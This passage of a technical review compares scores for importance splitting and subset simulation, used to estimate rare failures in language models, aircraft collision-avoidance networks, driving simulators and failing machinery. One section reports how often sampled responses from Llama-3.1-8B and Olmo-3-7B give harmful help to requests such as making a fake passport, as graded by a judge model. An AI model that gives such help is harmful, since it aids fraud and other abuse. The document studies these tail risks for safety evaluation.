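| Asymmetric | 1 | 670 | 7.9 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| Asymmetric | 2 | 20,500 | 2,000 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| Asymmetric | 4 | 4,500 | 860 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

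Under the symmetric loss, splitting beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Under the asymmetric loss, QLD beat splitting in all 24. QLD tends to overestimate, which the asymmetric loss penalizes less than underestimation. Splitting is less biased overall, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Importance sampling does badly under both losses because it often finds no text that produces the target and returns zero.

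None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. A symmetric loss of 17 corresponds to an estimate wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 to a factor of about 1,300. The averages also depend heavily on the worst cases. In the two-layer model, splitting had a loss of 273 on hexadecimal text and an average loss of 19 on the other seven distributions.

The reference probabilities are noisy for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric loss. Splitting's advantage is greatest for rare targets. Among targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had lower loss than splitting in both the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against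 31).

Splitting is also much slower. In the two-layer model, one estimate took about seven minutes, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for importance sampling.

### An exact score on the wrong distribution

The margin identifies the event exactly, so the large errors must come from somewhere else. Parulekar and Liu checked whether they came from random variation between runs by repeating the estimate five times for each of 264 targets. The five runs typically differed by no more than about 25%, but the errors across targets had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to 1,300, depending on the model and distribution. Random variation between runs therefore explains little of the error.

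Slow mixing is also an unlikely cause. The sampler accepted about 57% of its proposals, as intended, and a particle's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier value within tens of the 900 steps. This test would not detect particles stuck in one of several separate regions, since their scores could still vary freely within that region.

The fitted distribution is the remaining possible source of error. Splitting estimates the probability that a random draw from this distribution makes the target token win, which can differ from the probability for real text. The 65,536 activations used for fitting include almost no events with probabilities below 10⁻⁵, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tails. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 with probability 10⁻⁹, while a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom does so with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴. The margin ignores the length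 of the activation vector, but the tails still affect it because one extreme coordinate changes the vector's direction.

Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, counting how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal text, the share fell from 92% with a normal distribution to 50% with a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and 0% with three. The choice mattered much less for the other two input distributions. The experiment may not isolate the effect of the tails, however. According to their pseudocode, each Student-t has a scale of 1, so lowering the degrees of freedom also widens the whole distribution, raising the variance from 5/3 with five degrees of freedom to 3 with three.

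They also tried a version in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together. It reduced the share of severe underestimates on hexadecimal text from 8% to 0%, but there were only 12 targets, so the difference is a single token.

The results of Wu and Hilton's simplest method support the same conclusion. The method computes the margin for ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to those margins and uses it to estimate the probability that the margin reaches zero. ARC reports that this did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

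A richer model of activations might help. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations, but that model would also have to extrapolate to events missing from its training data. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how the statistics of activations change from layer to layer instead of fitting them to samples. This method beat several sampling baselines at low probabilities, but only on networks with random weights.

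### Other scores

Parulekar and Liu report results only for the margin, so their paper doesn't show how much the choice of score matters. Their experiments vary the sampler, the fitted distribution, the place in the model where they sample activations, and the tuning settings. Replacing the Student-t distribution with a normal one made the tuning loss about five times higher in the median comparison, and replacing the gradient-based sampler with a simple random walk about doubled it.

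The target's logit, which guides random-walk importance sampling, couldn't simply replace the margin, because a token can have a high logit while another token has a higher one. Importance sampling still works because it checks whether each sampled text produces the target.

A more promising score is the distance, in whitened coordinates, from a particle to the nearest activation that produces the target. This would rank particles by how far they still have to move, much as dividing a classifier's margin by the length of its gradient does. QLD already computes this distance from the centre of the distribution when it chooses its direction, but computing it for every proposed move would take a lot of computation. A better score could make the runs more reliable, but they would still converge to the probability under the fitted distribution.

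## Neural controllers: measuring how close a trajectory came to breaking a rule

A neural network that steers a vehicle fails by breaking a safety rule, so splitting needs a numerical score that measures how close a trajectory came to breaking it. For a classifier or a language model, which fails by producing a particular output, the score comes from the logits.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is an example of this for a single decision. Its 45 small networks are a standard test in formal verification research. According to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and computes a number for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice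 with the lowest number.

Property 2, one of its ten standard rules, applies when the intruder is distant and slow (at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second) and the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that case, the number for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five, which would make staying on course the least recommended action. Of the 45 networks, 34 break this rule somewhere in the region it covers.

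*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) estimates how often a random input from the region breaks the rule. It subtracts the clear-of-conflict output from the largest of the five outputs and counts a negative result as a violation. Taken literally, this result can never be negative, because the largest of five numbers is at least as large as each of them. The maximum has to run over the other four outputs. With z₁ as the clear-of-conflict output, a usable score is

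s = z₁ − max(z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅),

which reaches zero when the rule fails. It has the same form as the margin for a target token. A rule against recommending "clear of conflict" would need min(z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅) − z₁ instead, because the system picks the lowest output.

Most controllers need rules about whole trajectories, because a single bad piece of advice doesn't always cause a collision, and reasonable advice at every step can still lead to one.

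### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

Every such rule has a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory was from breaking the rule. The value is computed from the parts of the rule.

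| Part of the rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x is at least b | x − b |
| x is at most b | b − x |
| not P | minus the robustness of P |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two |
| P or Q | the larger of the two |
| always P | the smallest value of P over the time interval |
| eventually P | the largest value of P over the time interval |

In the aviation example, two aircraft are safe at a given moment if they have enough horizontal or vertical separation. The robustness at that moment is therefore the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the margins are 100 and 200 feet, so the robustness is 200 feet. The robustness of the whole flight is the lowest robustness at any moment.

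A trajectory obeys the rule if its robustness is positive and breaks it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive, but simulated distances and speeds almost never land exactly on a limit. The score for splitting is minus the robustness, and the failure threshold is zero. If the formula describes the dangerous event instead of the rule, the score is the robustness without the minus sign. In *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023), for example, the formula is true if the time to a collision eventually falls below one second, and its robustness is the largest value of one second minus that time over the trajectory.

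### Units and hidden conditions

Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 150 m from all others and never bank by more than 30 degrees. Run A comes no closer than 180 m to any other aircraft and banks by at most 28 degrees, so it has 30 m and 2 degrees to spare. Run B has 3 m and 10 degrees to spare.

| | Run A | Run B | Closer to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin, in metres and degrees | 2 | 3 | A |
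| Smallest margin, in kilometres and degrees | 0.03 | 0.003 | B |
| Smallest margin, each divided by its limit | 0.067 | 0.02 | B |

Changing metres to kilometres reverses the ranking, although the rule and the runs are the same. In metres, run A's bank angle determines its score, so run A could come 27 m closer to the other aircraft without changing the score. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a rule mixing units compares incompatible quantities, and recommends dividing each quantity by its known operating range. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, which happens where the rule takes a maximum. The rule here takes a minimum, so the variable with small values dominates.

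Dividing by the limit is also somewhat arbitrary. A machine running 10 degrees below a limit of 100 °C has a margin of 10% in Celsius but 2.7% in kelvins, and the division is undefined when the limit is zero. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness by the range of each signal and observes that one run can then be closer to a violation than another relative to the signal's range, but further from it in absolute terms.

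The relevant scale for splitting is how much each quantity varies from run to run. Suppose that the closest separation in a random run is normally distributed with a mean of 350 m and a standard deviation of 50 m, and that the steepest bank is independently normal with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Breaking the separation rule takes a deviation of four standard deviations, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breaking the bank rule takes five, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Breaches of the separation rule therefore make up 99% of failures. The table shows what happens at the first level of a run with 1,000 particles that keeps the top 10%.

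| Margins in the score | Survivors that qualify by their separation | Expected number among the 100 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Metres and degrees | 0.06% | 0.06 |
| Divided by the limits | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Divided by the standard deviations | 91% | 91 |

With raw margins, nearly every run starts with no particles close to the main kind of failure. Dividing the margins by their limits helps a little, but 57% of runs still start with none. As with a classifier's rival classes, the sampler can recover if the two quantities vary independently. But aircraft often bank hard to keep apart, which links the two quantities, and the estimate may then end near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

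The standard deviations can be calculated from the first population of particles, without extra simulation. They describe typical runs, so they can be misleading when a quantity has heavy tails. Another option is to run splitting separately for each condition, as for separate failure regions, so that no common scale is needed. Corso and colleagues describe a similar idea for finding single failures, in which an algorithm measures each variable's robustness separately and chooses which variable to pursue at each iteration.

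### Smoothed minima

Like the margin of a target token, the minimum has a gradient with jumps. A common replacement is the smoothed minimum of the margins r₁ to r_n,

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k r₁) + … + e^(−k r_n)),

which approaches the true minimum as k grows. Smoothing changes the ranking, because every margin now counts a little. Take run A with its margins divided by the limits, 0.2 and 0.067, and let k = 10. Its smoothed minimum is 0.043. If the separation margin falls from 0.2 to 0.08, the true minimum stays at 0.067, but the smoothed one drops to 0.004. The separation is no longer hidden.

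This works only for margins that differ by no more than a few multiples of 1/k, so smoothing can't correct a poor choice of units. With raw margins and k = 1, the smoothed values for runs A and B are 2.0 and 3.0, the same as before.

Smoothing also moves the failure threshold. The smoothed minimum can be lower than the true one by up to ln(n)/k, and n includes every time step. Over 40 steps with k = 10, a trajectory that keeps a steady margin of 0.3 gets a smoothed value of −0.07, which would count as a failure. Every real failure still has a negative value, so the estimate can be multiplied by the fraction of final particles that break the actual rule, the same correction used for a classifier's loss. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes averages as another alternative to the minimum and maximum. A plain average would need a similar check,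 since it can stay positive despite a brief violation.

### Scores for driving simulators

A simulator's record of whether a crash occurred gives splitting no intermediate levels. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) shows the same weakness in a search for dangerous scenarios. It compared a pass/fail result with a continuous measure, the car's largest sideways displacement, in four sets of ten simulations. The continuous measure guided the search towards critical scenarios, whereas with the pass/fail result the search relied on random exploration to find one.

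The minimum distance to another vehicle is continuous but does not account for speed. Two cars in neighbouring lanes may safely pass within 1.5 m of each other, while a car 10 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s is half a second from a collision.

Time to collision (TTC) combines the two. For a car following another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. *AgentDrive* (2026) takes the smallest TTC in a simulation and classes a value below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and one from 0.5 to 1 second as a near miss. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes newer versions that work in two dimensions. They predict the future positions of both vehicles and return the earliest time at which these overlap.

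TTC is undefined when the rear car is not faster than the front car, and programs usually set it to infinity. Two cars 2 m apart at the same speed then get the same score as two cars 100 m apart, although the first pair is far more likely to crash if the front car brakes. As with the first queue in the two-queue network, the score does not reflect the build-up to failure. In a run that keeps the top 10%, these ties matter only if more than 90% of the particles have an infinite TTC.

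One way to remove the ties is to use the inverse of TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap. It ranks approaching cars exactly as TTC does and is negative for cars that are moving apart. But it ranks separating cars poorly. Of two pairs separating at 1 m/s, it places the pair with the 100 m gap closer to failure than the pair with the 2 m gap. Pairs at equal speeds still tie at zero.

A fixed TTC threshold also counts fast approaches as failures at larger gaps than slow ones. At a threshold of 0.1 seconds, a car closing at 20 m/s fails when the gap is 2 m, while one closing at 0.5 m/s fails only at 5 cm.

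Several reviews doubt how well such measures reflect the risk of a real crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that countless encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, so the measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute risk. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) objects that they rely on assumptions about motion rather than records of actual collisions. Splitting uses only the ranking until the last level, so this criticism applies mainly to the failure threshold. A run whose last level is a TTC of 0.5 seconds estimates how often TTC falls that low, which can be much more often than cars crash.

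### Splitting with time to collision

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) adopted the minimum TTC because correct driving is hard to define. For example, if a car runs a red light to avoid a collision and nobody is harmed, it is unclear whether it behaved correctly. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) then used the same score for splitting. It tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated kilometre of highway with five other cars.

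Each particle was a list of 426 random numbers, which set the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. A simulation lasted up to ten seconds. At every time step, the program calculated the time to collision (TTC), which is how long OpenPilot's car would take to touch each of the other cars if all of them kept their current velocities. The particle's safety value was the smallest TTC in the whole simulation. Failure meant a value below 0.1 seconds, which includes some extremely close calls that don't end in a crash.

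This happened in about one simulation in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 starting particles and compared it with plain sampling that used the same number of simulations. At a threshold of 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten. For thresholds above 0.8 seconds, where failures occur more often than once in 1,000 simulations, plain sampling was more accurate. The paper's larger gain, about a hundredfold, came from training a generative model on the failures splitting had found and then sampling from it.

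The failures fell into four groups, which combined sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. Splitting therefore reached slow, glancing collisions even though TTC favors fast approaches. Norden and colleagues still warn that a single score introduces bias and suggest using several risk measures. Later, *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) applied splitting with a TTC threshold to a driving controller trained by trial and error. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners reported that they already use similar methods but consider scenarios with many variables a key limitation.

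### Splitting with traffic rules

Norden and colleagues treated the simulation as an input problem: the sampler changes the 426 numbers and then replays the whole drive. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) treated driving as a path problem, with robustness as the score. Their simulated car has to change lanes around an obstacle in 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The randomness comes from errors in the car's perception, which they modelled on a real laser-based detector.

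Their algorithm computes the robustness of each trajectory up to every time step. This shows where a surviving trajectory first crossed the current level, which is where copying should stop. They started with 250 trajectories and discarded 25 per round. The reference values in the table come from 100,000 plain simulations, and the spread is over five repetitions.

| Traffic rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain sampling, 250 runs | Learned importance sampling |
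|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | (8.8 ± 6.2) × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | (1.5 ± 2.1) × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | (4.7 ± 3.4) × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | (3.5 ± 18) × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave the most accurate averages, but it also used more computation than plain sampling. At probabilities like those of the first three rules, splitting needs roughly 45 to 60 rounds to reach failure, which adds more than 1,000 partial simulations to the initial 250. Plain sampling with that much computation would have had a smaller spread than splitting on all three rules. An ideal score would give splitting a relative error of about 15% with 250 trajectories, but the observed spread is 70% to 105% of the reference value. Robustness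 therefore seems to be a poor substitute for the hitting probability, although five repetitions measure the spread only roughly. For the rarest rule, splitting's estimate is seven times the reference value, which is itself based on about five failures.

Innes and Ramamoorthy also report rounds in which all trajectories had identical robustness, so the algorithm had no survivors to copy. For the rule with the rarest violations, discarding too few or too many trajectories per round made this much more common. A likely cause is that the robustness of an "always" rule is the worst value so far. Copies of a trajectory share its past, so they tie unless something worse happens later.

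Rules with "eventually" cause a different problem. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. At the start, the vehicle is far from the goal, so the robustness of the partial run is strongly negative, as if the rule were already broken. Every trajectory would cross the level at the first step, so the algorithm would copy nothing and simulate the entire run again. All four traffic rules avoid this problem because they have the form "always", where the value can only get worse as the run goes on.

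### Time left

A vehicle 900 feet from its goal is in no danger of failing with 95 seconds left but is almost certain to fail with one second left. A score for a path problem should therefore depend on both the current state and the time remaining.

The effect is easy to calculate for a particle in random motion that must be above a threshold a at time T. If its position x changes by a normally distributed amount with a variance of one per unit of time, its hitting probability at time t is

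1 − Φ((a − x)/√(T − t)),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A particle one unit below the threshold succeeds with probability 16% if one unit of time remains, and with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ if 0.04 units remain. A score that uses only the position ranks these two particles equally.

Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, show how this can ruin a run. With the position as the score, splitting pushes every trajectory above the threshold at some time. But the trajectories can fall back before T, and if all of them do, the estimate is zero. Their replacement is

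- x − a, if the particle is at or below the threshold
- t/T, if it is above the threshold.

Up to a score of zero, the levels work as before and select trajectories that exceed the threshold at some time. Higher levels select trajectories that are above it at progressively later times, until the score reaches 1 for those above it at time T. The estimate can be zero only if all the trajectories tie.

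One test estimated the probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁶, that a particle constantly pulled back towards zero is above 3.2 at time T. Each setting had 10,000 runs of 100 trajectories.

| T | Runs with the position score that gave a non-zero estimate | Variance with the position score, relative to the new score | Variance with the new score, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 1.3 | 6.5 |
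| 8 | 43% | 1.4 | 14 |

The new score reduces the variance only slightly. Its main benefit is that every run gives a usable estimate, which matters when there is time for only a few runs.

In another test, a particle drifts downwards and has to finish above its starting point. With the least noise, the probability was 7.7 × 10⁻¹³, and only 1% of runs with the position score gave a non-zero estimate. Bréhier and Lelièvre also tried a threshold that rises in a straight line from zero to *a*. A particle that climbs above *a* early has to resist the drift for the rest of its trajectory, so early peaks are a poor sign of success. After accounting for computation, the rising threshold was about six times as efficient as the position score at a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and about twice as efficient at 7.7 × 10⁻¹³. At the lower probability, even the fixed-threshold version had a variance about 3,000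 times the ideal.

The largest gain came from a particle driven around a circle, where the rare event is an unusually high average speed. One score was the distance travelled so far, and the other was the particle's pace, which is that distance divided by the time elapsed. The two were equally efficient when the event had a probability of 8%, but at about 10⁻⁷ the pace score was 35 times as efficient, counting computing time. The printed estimate from the distance score there is almost nine times higher than the one from the pace score, far outside its error, and probably has a misprinted exponent.

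### Hidden clocks

Two recent papers compare scores for machines whose parts fail and are repaired at random times. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde et al., 2025) starts with the example of a computer that runs on grid power and has a backup battery. The system fails if the grid fails while the battery is being replaced. The battery lasts between 9.8 and 12 time units, replacing it takes at most 0.1, and the grid first fails after 18 to 20.

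The first battery replacement can't lead to failure, because the grid never fails that early, but a score based only on which parts are working counts it as progress. The quickest route to failure is two short battery lives in a row, followed by a late grid failure. If the battery's timer starts at 9.9 and the grid's at 19.9, four events are enough to reach failure, but if the grid's timer starts at 18.4 instead, it takes 14.

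The main experiment estimated the probability that the four parts of a system fail in a certain order within 1,248 units of time. The probability was about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, based on 318 million plain simulations run over 30 hours. Each of the other methods was given 30 minutes.

| Method | Estimate and 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | (1.8 ± 3.6) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score without timers | (7.1 ± 7.0) × 10⁻⁷ |
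| Splitting, score with timers, looking 10 events ahead | (4.3 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score with timers, looking 22 events ahead | (11 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁷ |

The margin for plain sampling is too small because it was calculated from a single failure. At the true probability, it would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so splitting without timers was no better than plain sampling. The best score with timers had a margin five times smaller than the score without them, a reduction that would otherwise take about 25 times as much computing time. Looking further ahead than the ten events that the failure requires slowed the simulation and made the result worse. With a budget of 50,000 runs, only the scores with timers found any failures. Dengler and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this system to bring out the difference.

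Their score still leaves out the overall deadline. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, account for the time remaining and stop any run that can no longer fail before the deadline. In the battery example, the quickest route takes at least 19.6 units of time, so a run with less than that remaining at the start has a hitting probability of zero along that route. Similarly, a driving simulation can be stopped if one second remains and the gap would take two seconds to close at full speed.

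The 2026 paper also redraws the parts' timers during the run and scores a state by the best outcome still possible. A particle then doesn't need to start with the right combination of timers. These changes made the estimates substantially more accurate in tests on two systems of failing parts and a two-queue network. But the benefit depends on the timers having limits. If every timer can take any positive value, as with exponentially distributed lifetimes, redrawing makes every order of events possible again, and the score becomes the same as one that ignores time.

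## Whole responses from language models: judge grades and measured severity

No single token determines whether a response is harmful, flattering or invented, so these failures have no built-in margin and must be scored from the finished response. For harm, the score is usually a grade from a second model, called a judge. For failures such as endless output, a program can measure the severity directly.

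Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix a request, such as how to make a fake passport, and estimate how often a model's random responses to it are harmful. They judge harm with a small language model trained to grade responses to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The grades run from 1 (a refusal or no useful help) to 5 (the fullest possible help) and correspond to scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A response counts as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more.

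Harmful responses in this sense can be very rare. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with importance sampling, using a version of the model altered to make harmful responses more common. Splitting could estimate the same probabilities using the grade as the score. To move a particle, a sampler could keep the beginning of a response, regenerate the rest, and reject the result if its grade falls below the current level.

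### Grades, logits and averages

A grade with five possible values gives splitting at most four useful levels. Angell and colleagues use a finer scale for flattery and invented facts. They ask a larger model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the response shows the trait and how coherent it is. A response counts as a failure if both ratings are at least 50. Because both conditions must hold, the matching score is the smaller rating minus 50. This score has 101 possible values, but a judge that usually answers in multiples of ten will mostly use only 11 of them.

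The judge's logits can give a nearly continuous score. The StrongREJECT judge gives its grade as a single number, so it computes a logit for each of the five grades. If the judge outputs the grade with the largest logit, the score

max(z₄, z₅) − max(z₁, z₂, z₃)

reaches zero exactly when a grade of 4 or 5 wins. The average grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities, is also nearly continuous but describes a different event. If the judge gives a 55% probability to grade 5 and 45% to grade 1, the response gets the top grade, yet its average is 0.55 on the scale from 0 to 1, well below the threshold of 0.75.

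Logits break ties, but the resulting order may not reflect how close each response is to failure. Two refusals can get different margins because one is more politely worded, although neither is closer to a harmful response. Splitting then passes through more levels without moving towards failure.

When a judge's interface returns only text, its logits are unavailable, but several randomly sampled ratings can be averaged instead. Averaging eight ratings on a five-grade scale gives 33 possible scores but takes eight times as many judge calls. Plain refusals that get the lowest grade all eight times still tie with one another.

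### What ties cost

Suppose a random response to some request gets a grade above zero with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a grade of at least 0.75 with probability 10⁻⁵. In a run with 1,000 initial particles, the chance that they all tie at zero is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

The run can only continue by drawing more independent responses until enough of them have positive grades, which is plain sampling. Estimating a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with a 10% error takes about 500,000 responses, while estimating the failure probability directly takes 10 million. Splitting can therefore reduce the number of responses by at most a factor of 20, the ratio of the two probabilities, however well the later levels work.

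The later levels reduce the saving further. With a perfect sampler and effort divided optimally between the two stages, an overall error of 10% takes about 564,000 responses, 18 times fewer than plain sampling. If each new sample in the second stage takes 100 sampler steps, the total rises to 1.3 million, about 8 times fewer than plain sampling. With a perfect sampler, a score without ties would need only about 22,500 responses, in five levels of 4,500 particles.

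Adding more grades between 0.25 and 1 would hardly change these figures, because the second stage already takes little compute. A finer scale would help only if it gave different grades to responses that now all get zero.

### How adaptive levels must count ties

When only some of the particles tie, a run can continue, but the estimate has to use the fraction that survives. The version of splitting that replaces one particle at a time multiplies its estimate by 1 − 1/N at each iteration. If r particles share the lowest score and the algorithm removes them all, the correct factor is 1 − r/N.

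*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that ignoring tied scores makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. Walter's test simulates a randomly moving particle in such large time steps that about 60% of trajectories fall straight back into the safe set and share the lowest score. The true probability is 0.068, but according to his formulas, the uncorrected estimate converges to about 0.094 if each replacement must score strictly higher than the trajectory it replaces, and to about 0.037 if an equal score is enough. The corrected estimates averaged 0.068 over 10,000 runs.

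If a replacement only needs an equal score, a value that comes up r times contributes a factor of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r). Walter also gives a version that attaches a random number to each particle and uses it to decide which tied replacements count, which makes the usual formula correct again.

Allowing equal scores means the run never returns zero, because each particle keeps drawing until it finds a higher score. But it does not reduce the number of draws needed for the first step. In the judge example, a particle needs 5,000 draws on average to get its first positive grade. Reducing the error for this step to 10% takes about 100 particles, so the total is again 500,000 draws.

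Discrete scores can work well when no single jump is too large. Walter estimated the probability, 6 × 10⁻²⁰, that 75 random true-or-false values satisfy all of 325 logical conditions, using the number of satisfied conditions as the score. With 1,000 particles, the version that allows equal scores had a relative error of about 18%. An existing method that gives the problem a continuous score had an error of 33%, compared with 12% in theory, because its conditional sampler worked less well.

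Ties also affect path problems, where several trajectories can share the same highest score. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that the estimate is still correct on average if the algorithm handles these ties properly when it sets levels and chooses which trajectories to copy.

### A version of subset simulation for jumps

Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022), in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, changed subset simulation to handle jumps in the score. Their method starts each level with a fixed number of samples, such as 1,000, and finds the score that cuts off the top 10%. If this is also the lowest score in the population, only samples with higher scores qualify for the next level. Otherwise, samples at or above the cutoff qualify. If too few qualify, for example fewer than 50, the method extends its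 Markov chains until enough do. The factor for the level is the number of samples that qualify divided by the number drawn.

Ordinary subset simulation always uses a factor of 0.1, which can be badly wrong when many samples tie. Chan and colleagues tested this with a random variable that has seven possible values, only the most extreme of which is a failure. In the first version, 10% of samples reach the third-lowest score or better, and 50% reach the second-lowest or better. If by chance only 99 of 1,000 samples reach the third-lowest score, the cutoff drops to the second-lowest. The level set then holds half of all inputs, but the algorithm still multiplies by 0.1.

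The second version of the test has one large jump, from a probability of 3 × 10⁻² to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A third test used a model of a 39-node power grid, which fails when its efficiency drops below 30% of normal.

| Test | Ordinary subset simulation | New method | Plain sampling with as many evaluations as the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven values, moderate jumps | 98% too low on average | 3.5% too high on average, error 38%, 5,970 evaluations | error 409% |
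| Seven values, one large jump | never finishes | 2.4% too high on average, error 24%, 44,737 evaluations | error 150% |
| Power grid | not applicable | 0.9% bias, error 34%, 9,507 evaluations | error about 145% |

In the second test, only about one sample in 600 crosses the large jump, so collecting 50 that do takes about 30,000 samples. The method still beats plain sampling because the jump comes late, after the particles have reached a set with probability 3%.

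A jump at the start, where most samples tie at the lowest score, is worse. In another test, the score was the total loss from several components, each of which fails with probability 10⁻³. With one component, 99.9% of samples tie at a loss of zero, and the new method did about as well as plain sampling. With 50 components the jump was smaller, and the new method was clearly more accurate than plain sampling, using only about 4,000 evaluations. The judge example resembles the case with one component. Collecting 50 responses with positive grades would take about 250,000 draws, and that step alone would add an error of 14%.

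### RareTrap: length and repetition as scores

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids judges by studying failures that a program can measure. Its method, RareTrap, uses subset simulation to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write far too much or repeat itself.

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so RareTrap represents each one by a point that can move in small steps. It builds the prompt with a small surrogate model, which can differ from the model under test:

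1. Draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. For each of the 40 positions in the prompt, compute the point μ + C^(1/2) Q R z in the surrogate's embedding space, where every token has its own vector. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the token vectors, Q is a fixed random set of 200 directions, and R is a fixed random rotation that differs between positions.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token.
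4. Convert the 40 tokens to text and send the text to the model under test.

The resulting prompts are short strings of characters from many scripts, with no clear request. One reason may be that the map keeps its points close to μ. In a 4,096-dimensional embedding space, their average squared distance from μ is only about 5% of that of real tokens, so the nearest tokens tend to be those near the centre. Eshra and colleagues caution that the estimates are reference measures for comparing models and do not describe how often failures occur in normal use.

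The first score is the number of tokens in the response, and a response fails if it has 20,000 or more. The second is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the fraction of n-token sequences in the response that are distinct. This score is near 0 for varied text and near 1 for heavily repetitive text, and a response fails if it scores 0.99 or more. If the three fractions are equal, a score of 0.99 means that about a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct.

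RareTrap first tries 200 prompts and, if at least 20 fail, reports the fraction that failed. Otherwise it increases the population to 1,000 and keeps the top 10% at each level. Each of the 100 survivors then takes nine sampler steps, and each step needs one response from the model.

The table shows results for all 12 models with the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, and therefore the same distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues did not measure repetition for the two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

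| Model | Probability of 20,000 tokens | Levels on the way, in tokens | Responses used | Probability of heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 3,700 | – |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2,035; 3,652 | 2,800 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 330; 562 | 2,800 | 0.0061 |
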